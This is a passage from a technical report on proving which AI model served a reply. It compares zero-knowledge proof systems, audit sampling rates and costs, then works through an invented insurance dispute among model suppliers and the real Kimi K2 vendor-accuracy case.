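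An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule than "the highest-ranked token". This is closer to what a customer needs, but its value depends on how strict the rule is, because any token from a cheap model that satisfies the rule will pass. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. If a chatbot picks its tokens partly at random, a proof can therefore show that the tokens were plausible choices, but not that they came from the agreed seed.

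#### What Lean checked

FlashProve's strongest point is its mathematics. The team used Lean to prove that honest proofs pass, that false ones fail except with a tiny probability, and that proofs reveal nothing about the weights. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast C++ verifier for everyday use. Lean guarantees that the slow verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof.

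Some gaps remain between the theorems and the software. Pogorelec writes that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that the team doesn't promise they match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they match the paper. The prover is not formally checked. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false proof, but it could leak weights, because the prover adds the masks that hide them.

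### Sable

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including its ending and any random sampling. Solberg proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. This costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices, which implies about $2.50 an hour for the GPU. Given the stated overhead, computing the same tokens without a proof would cost 0.13 to 0.16 cents.

Long conversations cost more per token. A single run of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds and cost about 28 cents at the same price. Four runs of 4,096 tokens, the same number of tokens in total, took 253 seconds together. The difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. This work grows with the square of the length and makes up about half of the total at 16,384 tokens.

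Sable benefits much less than FlashProve from a mixture of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters. Yet Sable took 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 121.8 seconds on Qwen3-32B. By Solberg's own comparison, FlashProve needs one-eleventh to one-sixth as much time per active parameter and token as Sable does on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

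The proofs are also very large. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, thousands of times bigger than the text, and the proofs in Solberg's tests ranged from 106 to 477 MiB. Checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single CPU core.

Solberg plans to shrink the proofs through recursion. The provider would check the large proof and then produce a smaller proof that the check succeeded. The customer would receive only the smaller proof, which could also hide the weights. Solberg has built parts of this. Recursion would have to prove the verifier's hashing, which Solberg has reduced by a factor of 4.2. The same changes cut the 4,096-token proof from 360 MiB to its present size.

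For now, Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of open-weight models. They can afford the download, and open weights don't need hiding.

### DeepProve, NanoZK and Attestable

DeepProve is an open-source system from Lagrange Labs. Its documentation, *deep prove*, lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 as working from the first layer to the choice of the next token. In June, nikkolasg (2026) announced the release in *DeepProve is open source*, writing that anyone could now rerun the tests on Gemma 3 and GPT-2 but that the Llama 2 version was not yet optimised.

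Outsiders have already built on DeepProve's code, which is a good sign for its maturity. *Seal, Then Sample* uses the prover and verifier, and describes a weakness in how they handle normalisation. Their rules accept a small range of results instead of one exact answer, and nobody has proved that every result in the range leads to the same tokens. The paper does not claim zero knowledge, because its prototype adds no masks. This suggests that DeepProve's open code doesn't hide the weights without further work.

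NanoZK is at an earlier stage. Its proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model, but Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, and the smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768. At a width of 256, the test computer ran out of memory, even with 64 gigabytes. Wang projects that a GPU would need about 68 seconds per layer for GPT-2, or 14 minutes for the whole model. zkGPT took about 22 seconds on a CPU, so NanoZK would be slower, and its main advantage would be its small proofs.

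Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding on 11 August and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs for AI. Its technical post is more cautious, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's comparison of published figures. The post describes the benchmarks as alpha results from one H100, limited for now to a window of 16,000 tokens and to matrix multiplications in whole numbers. That window would be about 16 times as long as FlashProve's. noze also cites a 2025 preprint that reported a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core.

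### Proving part of a run

The most direct way to reduce the computation needed for a proof is to prove only part of the run. *Seal, Then Sample* divides a run into chunks of about half a layer each. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, and a random draw then selects which chunks it must prove. The provider always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer.

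On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them and produced a proof 6.8% as large. On Llama-2-70B, the prototype proved five of 163 chunks, including the two at the ends and three of the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, a single audit has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of catching it. A 50% chance would require 37 independent audits of the same fault, and a 95% chance would require 160.

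A provider that wants to save money has to fake more than one chunk. To skip half the work, it would have to fake about 80 of the 161, and three random samples would then miss all the fakes only 12.5% of the time. The 1.9% chance of catching a single faked chunk matters more when someone is willing to pay for nearly the whole run to change the answer.

Even the 12.5% holds only if the provider gets just one draw. If the draw comes from a hash of the provider's own commitments, the provider can fake half the chunks, see which ones it would have to prove, and start again if the draw is unfavourable. It would need about eight attempts on average, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore requires an outside service to record the commitments before an auditor or a public source of randomness supplies the draw. The prototype doesn't include that service.

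The prototype can also prove several requests together. Most of its proving time depends on the model's weights rather than the number of tokens, so proving twelve requests together took 181.9 seconds, while twelve separate proofs would take 6.5 times as long. But all twelve depend on the same random draw, so one lucky draw lets a provider cheat on all of them undetected.

#### What FlashProve-Next lets through

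Song's FlashProve-Next uses many more samples and allows for repeated attempts. At the default threshold, at least half of the computation has to be faulty before the guarantee applies. Each sample then misses the fault with a probability of at most one half, so 105 samples all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹. The system draws 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all. Stricter thresholds need more:

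| Share of faults tolerated | Samples | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The default is strict enough to catch crude cheating. When Song quantised all of a model's matrix multiplications, 68% of the computation counted as faulty by a direct measure and 100% by the system's stricter accounting.

Other large computational shortcuts still pass verification. When the text is long, a provider can ignore earlier tokens that receive little attention, because this changes each result by less than ordinary rounding does. On Qwen3-4B, Song estimates that a provider with perfect knowledge of which tokens to ignore could save 12% to 15% of the computation at 4,000 tokens and 34% to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more number from each attention step reduces those savings to 6% to 8% and 19% to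 37%.

Another trick, which Song calls prefix collapse, replaces the model's internal record of the prompt with zeros after an early layer. The later layers process the zeros correctly, so almost every check passes. In an 80-layer model that switches to zeros after layer 6, this would avoid 92% of the computation on the prompt, while only about 4% would count as faulty. Song excludes the trick from the guarantee on the grounds that a provider would use it only to fool the checks, but a dishonest provider would have reason to do that once customers relied on them. The reply would probably be worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

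Version 1 also excludes customer-chosen sampling settings, such as temperature, and text written by a second model, such as a summary of the first model's reasoning. Many commercial requests involve one or the other.

#### A check for one customer

Customers who need to convince only themselves may not need a proof. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system that gives the customer's computer a small set of precomputed random mixtures of the weights, which it uses to check the server's matrix multiplications as they arrive. For Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes instead of about 400, and the server does no extra work.

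This is the random matrix check from the previous section, with the questions prepared in advance. The customer must keep the questions secret, and someone with access to the weights must compute the mixtures. The result would be poor evidence in a dispute, because a third party can't know that the questions stayed secret.

### The model proved and the model served

FlashProve, Sable and *Seal, Then Sample* all prove the computation of an integer version of the model. Its most likely next token often differs from that of the floating-point version that companies normally serve.

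Sable's integer model agrees with the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. For *Seal, Then Sample* the figure is 84.8% to 84.9%, and for FlashProve it is 93.2% on one set of texts and 90.6% on another. These figures come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. FlashProve also starts from weights that somebody else had already compressed to 4 bits, which probably causes some of its disagreements.

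If two models had an independent 86.3% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they would write the same 20-token reply only about 5% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a model's own writing has fewer places than Wikipedia where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied. Even so, a provider that served the floating-point model and tried to prove that the integer model wrote its replies would fail on many honest ones.

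An integer version of a model can give different replies without giving worse ones. On Qwen3, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 8.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, and Solberg traces about a third of the increase to the use of 8-bit numbers in attention. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that TinyLlama produced nonsense when an early version stored the running result between layers in 12 bits, although a proof of that output would still have been valid. Raising the number of bits to about 24 fixed the problem.

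#### Serving the integer model

One answer is to give customers the integer model itself, as Solberg proposes. The provider then has to replace engines that others have spent years making fast with new serving software. It should also publish test results for the integer version, since the original model's results no longer apply. In return, if the weights are open, anyone can repeat the run on any chip and check that the tokens match exactly.

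#### Proving the native run

Song's approach leaves the serving software as it is and proves that its results are close enough. While the model runs, the software records the inputs and outputs of each step. For a sampled step, the prover recomputes the result from the recorded inputs inside the proof and shows that the recorded output differs by no more than rounding in that step could cause. Errors don't build up from layer to layer, because each check starts from recorded values.

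Song tested these limits on five models. In honest runs, none of the 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication or 1.96 million rows of other operations exceeded them. These results are encouraging but can't confirm Song's target of at most about one failed proof per million replies from an honest provider. Each reply involves hundreds of samples, so even one honest error per million blocks would cause far too many failures. Song relies instead on a mathematical argument that honest runs always pass if the GPU software keeps to its published rounding limits.

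The target has to be strict because failed proofs can leak secrets. If an honest provider can't prove replies where two tokens have nearly equal scores, a customer who sees which requests fail learns something about those hidden scores, and can learn more by sending many requests. Song raises this objection to serving a floating-point model while proving an integer one. It doesn't apply to Sable if the provider serves the integer model, since the proof then covers the run that produced the reply.

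FlashProve's optional setting falls between the two. It tests a finished reply against the integer model with a looser rule, so a reply from an ordinary server might pass even where the server's model and the integer model prefer different tokens. Loosening the rule lets more replies from honest servers pass, but also more from servers that substitute a cheaper model.

### How mature the systems are

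A lack of open code is no longer the obstacle. FlashProve is released under the Apache 2.0 licence and Sable under the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use. DeepProve's code is also public, as are FlashProve-Next's programs, Lean files and raw measurements.

Outside review has not kept up with the new systems. A conference accepted NanoZK, the least practical of them, but Sable, FlashProve and FlashProve-Next appeared in November 2026, so few people have had time to look for mistakes in them. Much of what is publicly known about FlashProve's limits comes from Solberg's and Song's papers, which compare it with their own competing systems. The Lean proofs leave reviewers less mathematics to check, but people still have to examine the programs and decide whether the theorems state the right guarantee.

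*Seal, Then Sample* needs review before anyone can rely on it. A real service would also first need a trustworthy setup like the one ZKTorch requires, because the paper's commitments use test parameters. The commitments also depend on an elliptic curve, whereas FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions.

Request length is a more immediate limit. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens. One router in the audit described earlier reported about 4,400 input tokens for a short question. If a hidden prompt was the reason, that prompt alone would be about four times FlashProve's maximum. Sable's 16,384 tokens are enough for many chats but not for a long contract or a coding assistant that reads dozens of files. *Seal, Then Sample* timed TinyLlama on contexts of only 8 and 16 tokens.

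FlashProve-Next has so far produced full-strength proofs only for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Song also ran it on Qwen3-4B with a few samples instead of 153, and on part of a live Qwen3-30B-A3B service without hiding the sampled weights. These tests show that the recording and proving software works on larger models, but not what resources a full-strength proof would require for them.

No provider is known to prove to paying customers which model produced their replies. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called FlashProve "intermediate progress" and tested it on Meta's model, not on Claude. Nobody has published a proof for a reply from a leading closed model, whose owners have the most to keep secret and whose customers have the fewest other ways to check.

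## Choosing a method and an audit rate

The choice of method depends above all on who might cheat. If only a router might cheat, a receipt signed by the host is enough, because the router can't forge it. If the host might cheat, its receipt is only "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect", as Song puts it. Attestation is stronger if the host can't tamper with the machine and uses chips that support it. Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, the companies' in-house AI chips.

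If the weights are open, anyone with suitable GPUs can rerun a request, which takes much less computation than generating a zero-knowledge proof. If the weights are closed, the customer's options are attestation, a zero-knowledge proof or an auditor to whom the provider grants access.

The buyer should then ask who has to be convinced. A buyer who is only deciding whether to change supplier can use a private test. A court or a regulator needs evidence it can check for itself, which means public-key signatures, and proofs whose random challenges come from a hash or a public source.

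The choice of method also depends on how soon the output must be verified. A program that acts on a reply within a second can wait for a signature but not for a proof that takes four minutes. A hospital reviewing a decision months later has time for the proof, as long as somebody has kept the data needed to generate it.

Finally, the buyer should estimate how much harm an undetected substitution would do. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, the harm is a slightly worse recipe, so a few random checks a day are plenty. If each reply decides an insurance claim, it may be worth checking them all.

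### The cost of a million replies a day

Suppose a provider serves Llama 4 Maverick on rented H100s and sends a million 1,000-token replies a day, all to prompts short enough to fit FlashProve's limit.

This report uses a GPU price of $3.39 an hour, which is near the market median for on-demand H100 rental cited in Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). On-demand prices range from about $2 to $12 an hour, according to the same source. One-year contracts are cheaper, but their hourly price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

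FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second, and Pogorelec reports that this takes at least 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. That implies each GPU normally processes about 7,900 tokens a second when reading a prompt, but writing is slower. If writing takes four times as long, the middle of the range given earlier, each GPU writes about 2,000 tokens a second. Writing the day's billion tokens then takes 140 GPU-hours, or $475. Proving them all takes 18 times as many GPU-hours.

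| Method | Added GPU time | Data stored per day | Time until evidence is ready | Added GPU or CPU cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | None | 0.5 GB | Milliseconds | Under $1 |
| Hourly log, added to receipts | None | 0.06 GB | Up to an hour | Under $1 |
| Rerunning every reply | 25% | 10 GB | Seconds | $119 |
| TEE attestation | 3–20% | 0.5 GB | Milliseconds | $14–95 |
| Proving every reply | 1,800% | 18.8 TB | About 4 minutes | $8,560 |
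| Proving 0.1% of replies | 1.8% | 18.8 GB | Minutes after selection | $8.56 |

The rerun row assumes a single pass over each finished reply and 10 kilobytes of stored text and settings. The low end of the attestation range comes from the patched servers described earlier, and the high end is the figure that *IMMACULATE* cites for an H100. The estimate assumes that confidential machines rent at the normal price. The proof estimates assume that FlashProve's setting for checking every token is as fast as its default, which may be optimistic. None of the rows includes staff, who would probably cost more than the hardware in every case except proving everything.

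The GPU price changes the cost of each method but not their ranking. Proving every reply would cost $5,050 a day if a GPU costs $2 an hour, and about $15,000 a day at Amazon's price. Sable gives a similar total for a different model. At the lowest price Solberg reports, 4.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving a billion tokens of Qwen2.5-32B would cost about $10,700.

Storing the proofs is also expensive. At two cents per gigabyte a month, one day's proofs cost $376 a month to keep, so after two years the storage has cost more than the GPUs that made the proofs.

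A provider that proves only 0.1% of its replies may still have a large cost that isn't in the table. It can't know in advance which replies it will have to prove, so if the proof system covers only an integer model, it must serve that model to everyone. Solberg compared serving engines on 32 simultaneous requests, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512. The integer engine produced 213 tokens a second, while SGLang produced 366 with an ordinary 8-bit version of the model. If the same ratio held here, serving the integer model would add about $340 a day, or 40 times the cost of the proofs. A provider that now serves 16-bit weights would lose no speed by switching, since SGLang produced only 196 tokens a second with those.

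### How many replies to check

If a provider substitutes a share *f* of its replies and somebody checks *n* of them at random, the probability that every check misses is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

At *f* = 5%, 59 checks leave a 4.8% chance of escaping detection, and 90 checks leave a 1% chance. Each FlashProve proof in this workload takes about nine seconds of GPU time, which costs 0.86 cents.

| Share substituted | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance | Cost of proofs for 99% |
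|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | $0.06 |
| 25% | 11 | 17 | $0.15 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | $0.77 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | $3.93 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | $39 |

The chance of detecting substitution depends on the number of replies checked and hardly at all on the size of the service. Proving 0.1% of a million replies means 1,000 proofs, enough to detect a substitution rate of 0.3% with 95% probability. For a service with 10,000 replies a day, the same percentage means ten proofs, which would miss a 5% substitution rate 60% of the time. A contract should therefore specify a number of checks instead of a percentage.

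An audit report should also state the period and customers it covers. Fifty-nine checks spread over a year include only about one reply from any given week, so they would probably miss a provider that substitutes another model for 5% of its replies during a single week. If a provider cheats only one customer, who sends 1% of the traffic, *f* is 1% for the whole service even though every reply to that customer is false, so that customer needs a separate sample.

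The formula assumes that a check always detects a substituted reply. If a check detects one only with probability *d*, the provider's chance of escaping detection is (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. Suppose an auditor uses FlashProve's default proofs, which cover one token, and the substitute model picks the same token as the real one 80% of the time. Then *d* is 20%, and catching a provider that substitutes 5% of replies takes 299 checks instead of 59. *IMMACULATE* gives a more extreme example, in which a test detects only 1% of bad replies and the provider cheats on 10% of replies. About 3,000 checks still give a 95% chance of detection.

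That example also assumes the test never flags an honest reply. A test with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would flag about three honest replies in 3,000, as many as the bad replies it was expected to find. The auditor would then need many more checks, or a second, stricter test for the replies the first one flags.

The added GPU time is the proving overhead multiplied by the share of replies proved. For a service that mostly reads long prompts and writes little, the overhead is 72 times, so proving 1% of replies adds 72% to GPU time and proving 0.1% adds 7.2%. For the workload considered here, the estimated overhead is 18 times, so the same audit rates add 18% and 1.8%.

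Small samples work because most cheating is meant to save money. *IMMACULATE* assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, since cheating on fewer would hardly be worthwhile. An ordinary reply in this workload costs the provider about 0.05 cents, so a substitute that is 90% cheaper saves about 0.04 cents. The penalty can therefore be small too. If the auditor checks one reply in a thousand, substitution loses money on average when the penalty for each false reply caught is above 43 cents.

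But this doesn't deter someone who wants to change one particular answer. If a false reply is worth $10,000 to the provider, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million. The buyer should check every reply like that.

### Drawing the sample after the replies are fixed

A provider that knows which replies a verifier will check can use the advertised model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, describes this weakness in methods that test the provider after it has replied, since the provider can send the test to the advertised model while a substitute serves ordinary users. Liu's remedy requires the provider to commit to a summary of the model's internal features at each position in the text before the verifier chooses which positions to open.

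Receipts and an hourly log can also make a provider commit to whole replies before it learns which ones will be checked. Suppose the provider sends 42,000 replies between nine and ten o'clock. At ten it publishes the root of a tree containing all their receipts, so it can't later change the record of what it sent. A few minutes later, a random number from a public source selects 42 entries, which the provider has to prove. If it substituted 5% of the replies, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Over two such hours, the chance is nearly 99%.

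The auditor must count a missing proof as a failed check. Otherwise, the provider can report a technical fault whenever the draw selects a substituted reply, and the audit will never detect a substitution.

Sampling real traffic also exposes private conversations, because whoever checks a proof needs to see the prompt and the reply. *IMMACULATE* avoids this by having the auditor pose as an ordinary user, collect replies and only then demand proofs for them. The method fails if the provider can recognise the auditor. An account that sends only test questions would be easy to spot, so the auditor needs realistic requests and several accounts.

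### Proving a single reply later

A clean audit is weak evidence about a single disputed reply. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance that the audit included that reply is only one in a thousand. The replies it did check are evidence of the service's general behaviour, but the provider might have had a special reason to cheat on the disputed one.

The provider can wait to prove a reply until someone asks. A single FlashProve proof takes 58.8 seconds, which costs 5.5 cents at $3.39 an hour. Paying to make and store a million proofs a day seems hard to justify if customers will only ask for a few of them.

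A late proof is useful only if it matches a receipt that the provider signed with the original reply. Song points out that creating a valid record afterwards takes at least as much computation as honest inference, so the provider saves no computation by waiting.

To keep this option open, somebody has to preserve:

- the exact weights, including adapters, and the random numbers behind a hiding commitment
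- the manifest, the files it lists and working copies of the proving and checking software
- every token the model read or wrote, including hidden prompts, earlier turns and tool results
- the seed, the customer's random number and the sampling settings
- the signed receipt, its inclusion proof and a timestamp that someone renews when necessary

At 10 kilobytes per reply, a year of these records takes up about 3.7 terabytes, which costs around $73 a month to store. Each 8-bit model version of Maverick's size adds about 400 gigabytes of weights, or $8 a month. Providers regularly retire old models, so the contract should specify how long they must keep the weights.

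An integer model's output is easier to prove after the fact, because rerunning the model gives exactly the same intermediate values. Song's system instead works from a record that the server makes during the run. If the provider deletes that record, it has to recreate the run, so it should also keep the batch sizes, software versions and GPU type.

### A router reselling open models

Here the customer may suspect the router, and the router may suspect its hosts. Each host should sign receipts that include the manifest hash, and the customer's program should accept only the host's signature.

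The router or a customer can check the hosts by rerunning a sample of replies with DiFR, the test that compares each token with the one the model should have picked. Rerunning 59 replies would take only a few seconds of GPU time once the model has loaded. Renting eight H100s for an hour costs about $27, and setup would take most of that hour.

DiFR can detect a crude substitution from a single reply, but it needs to pool several replies to detect a subtler one. If the host altered only one reply in twenty, the unaltered replies in the pool will mostly hide the change. A host that makes small changes to a few replies is therefore the hardest to catch with DiFR. Rerunning requests and checking for identical outputs would catch it, but the host would have to serve the model reproducibly.

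Zero-knowledge proofs add little here. They would mainly help a customer who has no access to suitable GPUs and doesn't trust anyone else to rerun the model.

### A closed-model provider facing the public

Customers of a closed model can't rerun it, and the provider probably owns the servers, which weakens attestation. The best combination would be a receipt for every reply, an hourly root in a witnessed public log, a weight commitment that an outside auditor has checked, and proofs for a random sample of replies and for any customer who asks. Proving 1,000 replies a day would cost less than $10 in GPU time.

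No provider can do all of this yet for ordinary traffic, since FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens and Song's system has produced full-strength proofs only for a very small model. A provider can start now with receipts, the log and the commitment, and add attestation if its chips support it. It should also keep the records listed above, because if the provers improve, it may be able to prove replies it sent before then, provided the new system supports the model version that produced them.

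### A regulated firm with an auditor

Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess 500 claims a day. The model produces far fewer replies than a public chatbot, and each one matters more. The insurer's auditor can also sign a confidentiality agreement and see material the public can't.

With an open-weight model, the insurer could prove every decision. A Sable proof costs about 28 cents for a run of 16,384 tokens, so proving 500 long claims a day would cost about $140. The insurer would have to use the integer version of the model and test it on its own kind of claims. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that a proof covering several requests reveals all their prompts to anyone who checks it. An auditor who is allowed to read every claim can check such a proof, but the insurer shouldn't send it to a claimant.

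If the model is closed, the auditor could rerun decisions inside a TEE that has checked the weights against the commitment. Neither the insurer nor the model's host should control the machine.

The insurer shouldn't be the only one keeping the records. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system for parties that barely trust each other. Devices on the network capture the evidence, and a separate, isolated facility evaluates random samples of it. A simpler system is enough for an insurer, which can send the hash of each claim file and each receipt to the auditor as they are created. The auditor can choose later which ones to examine.

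## Working through a dispute between suppliers

In this invented case, a pipe bursts in an empty house on 1 February. The owner comes home on 10 March, finds the kitchen ruined and files an insurance claim on 14 March. The policy allows 30 days to report damage, counted from the day the owner discovers it, so the claim is in time. But the insurer's AI assistant rejects it because it arrived 41 days after the burst.

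The insurer bought the assistant from an application builder. The builder sends the assistant's requests through a router, which should forward them to a host running an open-weight model, Model L. When the owner complains, the builder blames the model. The model's developer suspects that the host compressed it. The host insists that it ran the published weights. The router's operator claims only to pass messages along and suspects that the builder's hidden prompt is at fault.

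The insurer should correct the decision first and then find out which supplier, if any, owes it money. The owner shouldn't have to wait while the suppliers argue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot, and the passenger's main evidence of that advice was a screenshot.

### Preserving the records

The same day, the insurer asks all four companies in writing to stop routine deletion of anything connected with this request. An ordinary audit log won't be enough. Schmalbach points out that such a log holds the prompt, the reply, token counts and perhaps a model name, but facts about fallbacks, searches and regions are scattered across other systems or visible only to the provider.

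Some of the inputs are easy to lose. The assistant's request had four parts: the builder's hidden prompt, the owner's claim form, a policy clause retrieved by a search tool, and dates fetched from the claims database by another tool. By next week the search index may contain a newer policy, and the database entry may have changed to "rejected". The builder should save the raw tool results and a copy of its prompt before it tries to fix anything. The insurer should also hash and timestamp its own copies before sending them to anyone, so that it can later show they haven't been edited since.

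### Following the message

Each company now hashes its own copies of the request and the reply. The table shows the first four characters of each hash.

| Where the copy comes from | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's application | 7c1e | 91d0 |
| Router, on the builder's side | 7c1e | 91d0 |
| Router, on the host's side | e25b | 91d0 |
| Host | e25b | 91d0 |

Nobody altered the reply, but the router changed the request by merging two instruction messages into one. It has a signed transform record for the change and provides the text behind e25b. The merge is probably harmless, but it should be tested. This comparison works only if the companies hash the same fields with the same nonce, which is why Guan requires them to.

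Suppose the router's hash of the request it sent is 7c1e, the host's hash of the request it received is e25b, and no transform record explains the difference. The request changed somewhere between the two companies, and each could blame the other. The host's signature on a receipt doesn't help much, because a host that rewrote the request could claim it arrived that way. To settle the dispute, the router would also have to sign what it sends.

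The insurer then compares the reply with the letter the owner received, because the builder's application could have changed the text after the reply arrived. Finally, the insurer checks that the manifest hash in the host's receipt matches the one in the contract.

### Running it again

A technician accepted by all parties loads Model L with the settings in the manifest. The test shouldn't go through the router, which may send the request to a different host the next time. OpenRouter, for example, re-ranks each model's hosts about every five minutes by speed, tool-call record and benchmark scores. The technician also feeds the model the saved tool results instead of calling the tools again.

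When the technician reruns the request with the original seed, the model writes the same reply word for word. This confirms which model version produced the reply, but doesn't explain why it gave that reply. Because the model picks its words partly at random, a single run with a different prompt would prove very little, even if the answer changed. The technician therefore runs the original request 200 times with new seeds and counts the wrong rejections. The technician then changes one input, runs the request another 200 times, and restores that input before changing the next.

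### If the router substituted a model

In this outcome, the host's row in the table is empty. The host has no record of the request, and the router can't produce a receipt signed by the host. The builder's program had been accepting replies without one.

A missing receipt doesn't prove a substitution, because the host could have lost or hidden its records, but the bills are stronger evidence. That day the router charged its customers for 9,000 requests to Model L, while the host, its only source for that model, charged the router for 6,100. The technician then reruns the request on Model L and can't reproduce the reply. Rounding can't explain how Model L would have produced the third word. The technician tries the cheaper models that the router sells, and one of them, Model S, reproduces all 180 tokens, which is hard to explain as a coincidence.

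The router has broken its contract, but the substitution may not have caused the rejection. In 200 runs on the same request, Model S wrongly rejects the claim 70 times (35%) and Model L four times (2%). If Model L would have made 2 of every 35 such mistakes anyway, the probability that the substitution caused this one is

(35 − 2) / 35 = 94%

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate the probability that an exposure caused one patient's illness. If Model L had also failed 30% of the time, the formula would give only 14%. The router might then owe the difference in price between the two models, but probably not the cost of the mistake.

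### If the builder or the model was at fault

In the other two endings, the hashes and the receipt are in order and the rerun matches. The technician's counts tell them apart:

| What the technician changed | Wrong rejections in 200 runs: faulty prompt | Wrong rejections in 200 runs: model error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 9 |
| Hidden prompt | 5 | 8 |
| Retrieved policy clause | 181 | 11 |
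| Database result | 186 | 10 |
| Router's merged instructions | 183 | 9 |

The faulty prompt contains a line the builder wrote for an older policy: "Reject claims reported more than 30 days after the loss." Without that line, the mistake almost never occurs. The model followed the prompt, and everyone who relayed the message did so as instructed. The builder can still argue that the insurer approved the prompt, or that a good model would have detected the conflict between the prompt and the policy clause.

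When the model is at fault, no change makes a clear difference. The model misreads this claim in 4.5% of runs (about 2% to 8%, given the sample size). Every supplier delivered what it said it would. Whether any of them should pay depends on what they promised about accuracy, and the insurer may have to explain why nobody checked a rejection before sending it.

Real mistakes often have more than one cause. Suppose the database returns a single date without saying whether it is the date of the burst or of its discovery, and the hidden prompt tells the model to be strict about deadlines. The model gets the claim wrong 60% of the time. Labelling the date cuts the error rate to 5%, softening the prompt cuts it to 6%, and doing both cuts it to 4%. The database operator and the builder can therefore each truthfully say that the other could have prevented nearly all the mistakes.

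The two separate improvements, 55 and 54 points, add up to 109, but the largest possible improvement is 56. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the 56 points by averaging each fix's effect when it comes first and when it comes second. This gives the label 28.5 points and the prompt 27.5. A court does not have to use that formula, and may care more about who had promised to label the dates, who had been warned, or who could have fixed the problem more cheaply.

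### Sorting disputes by what proof can do

| Question | What cryptographic evidence contributes | What else the parties need |
|---|---|---|
| Which version wrote this reply? | Can settle it, with a receipt and either a matching rerun or a proof | A manifest that covers the whole version |
| Who altered a message? | Can settle it if every company signs what it sends | Otherwise, the two neighbours' own records |
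| Did someone edit the records later? | Can settle it, with a log or timestamp from the time | Copies of the original text |
| Did a substitution cause the mistake? | Fixes which models and inputs to compare | Repeated runs and a standard of proof |
| Was the model defective? | Shows only which model to examine | Error rates, promises and a legal standard |
| How should two causes share the blame? | Shows what each party contributed | A contract or a judge |
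| Was one model trained on another's outputs? | Almost nothing | Training data and account records |

The evidence is strongest for facts about a particular message and weakest for questions that depend on a standard of how good a model should be.

### Kimi K2 and its hosts

One of the best-documented real disputes of this kind concerns Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Many companies host it, and some of their services performed noticeably worse than Moonshot's own. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes performance as inconsistent across vendors and hard for customers to check.

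Moonshot responded with a public test. It sends a host a fixed set of conversations in which the model may use software tools, then compares its tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running that test on vLLM with the published weights. In 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The vLLM version made 218 valid calls. A customer who saw those numbers might well have accused the host of substituting a cheaper model.

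The weights were correct. When the engineer bypassed vLLM's formatting by writing out the full prompt and sending it straight to the model, most of the failures disappeared. vLLM had been leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's text. This happened because Kimi's template code accepted the relevant setting without declaring it by name, and vLLM discards undeclared settings for security reasons. The engineer also found that vLLM turned empty messages into stray programming text and discarded tool calls whose IDs were in a slightly different format.

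After the repairs, valid calls rose to about 1,000, but the model also made more than 300 invalid ones, some of them to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from choosing tokens that would call an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent, so a customer comparing the two services was comparing the same weights with and without this safeguard.

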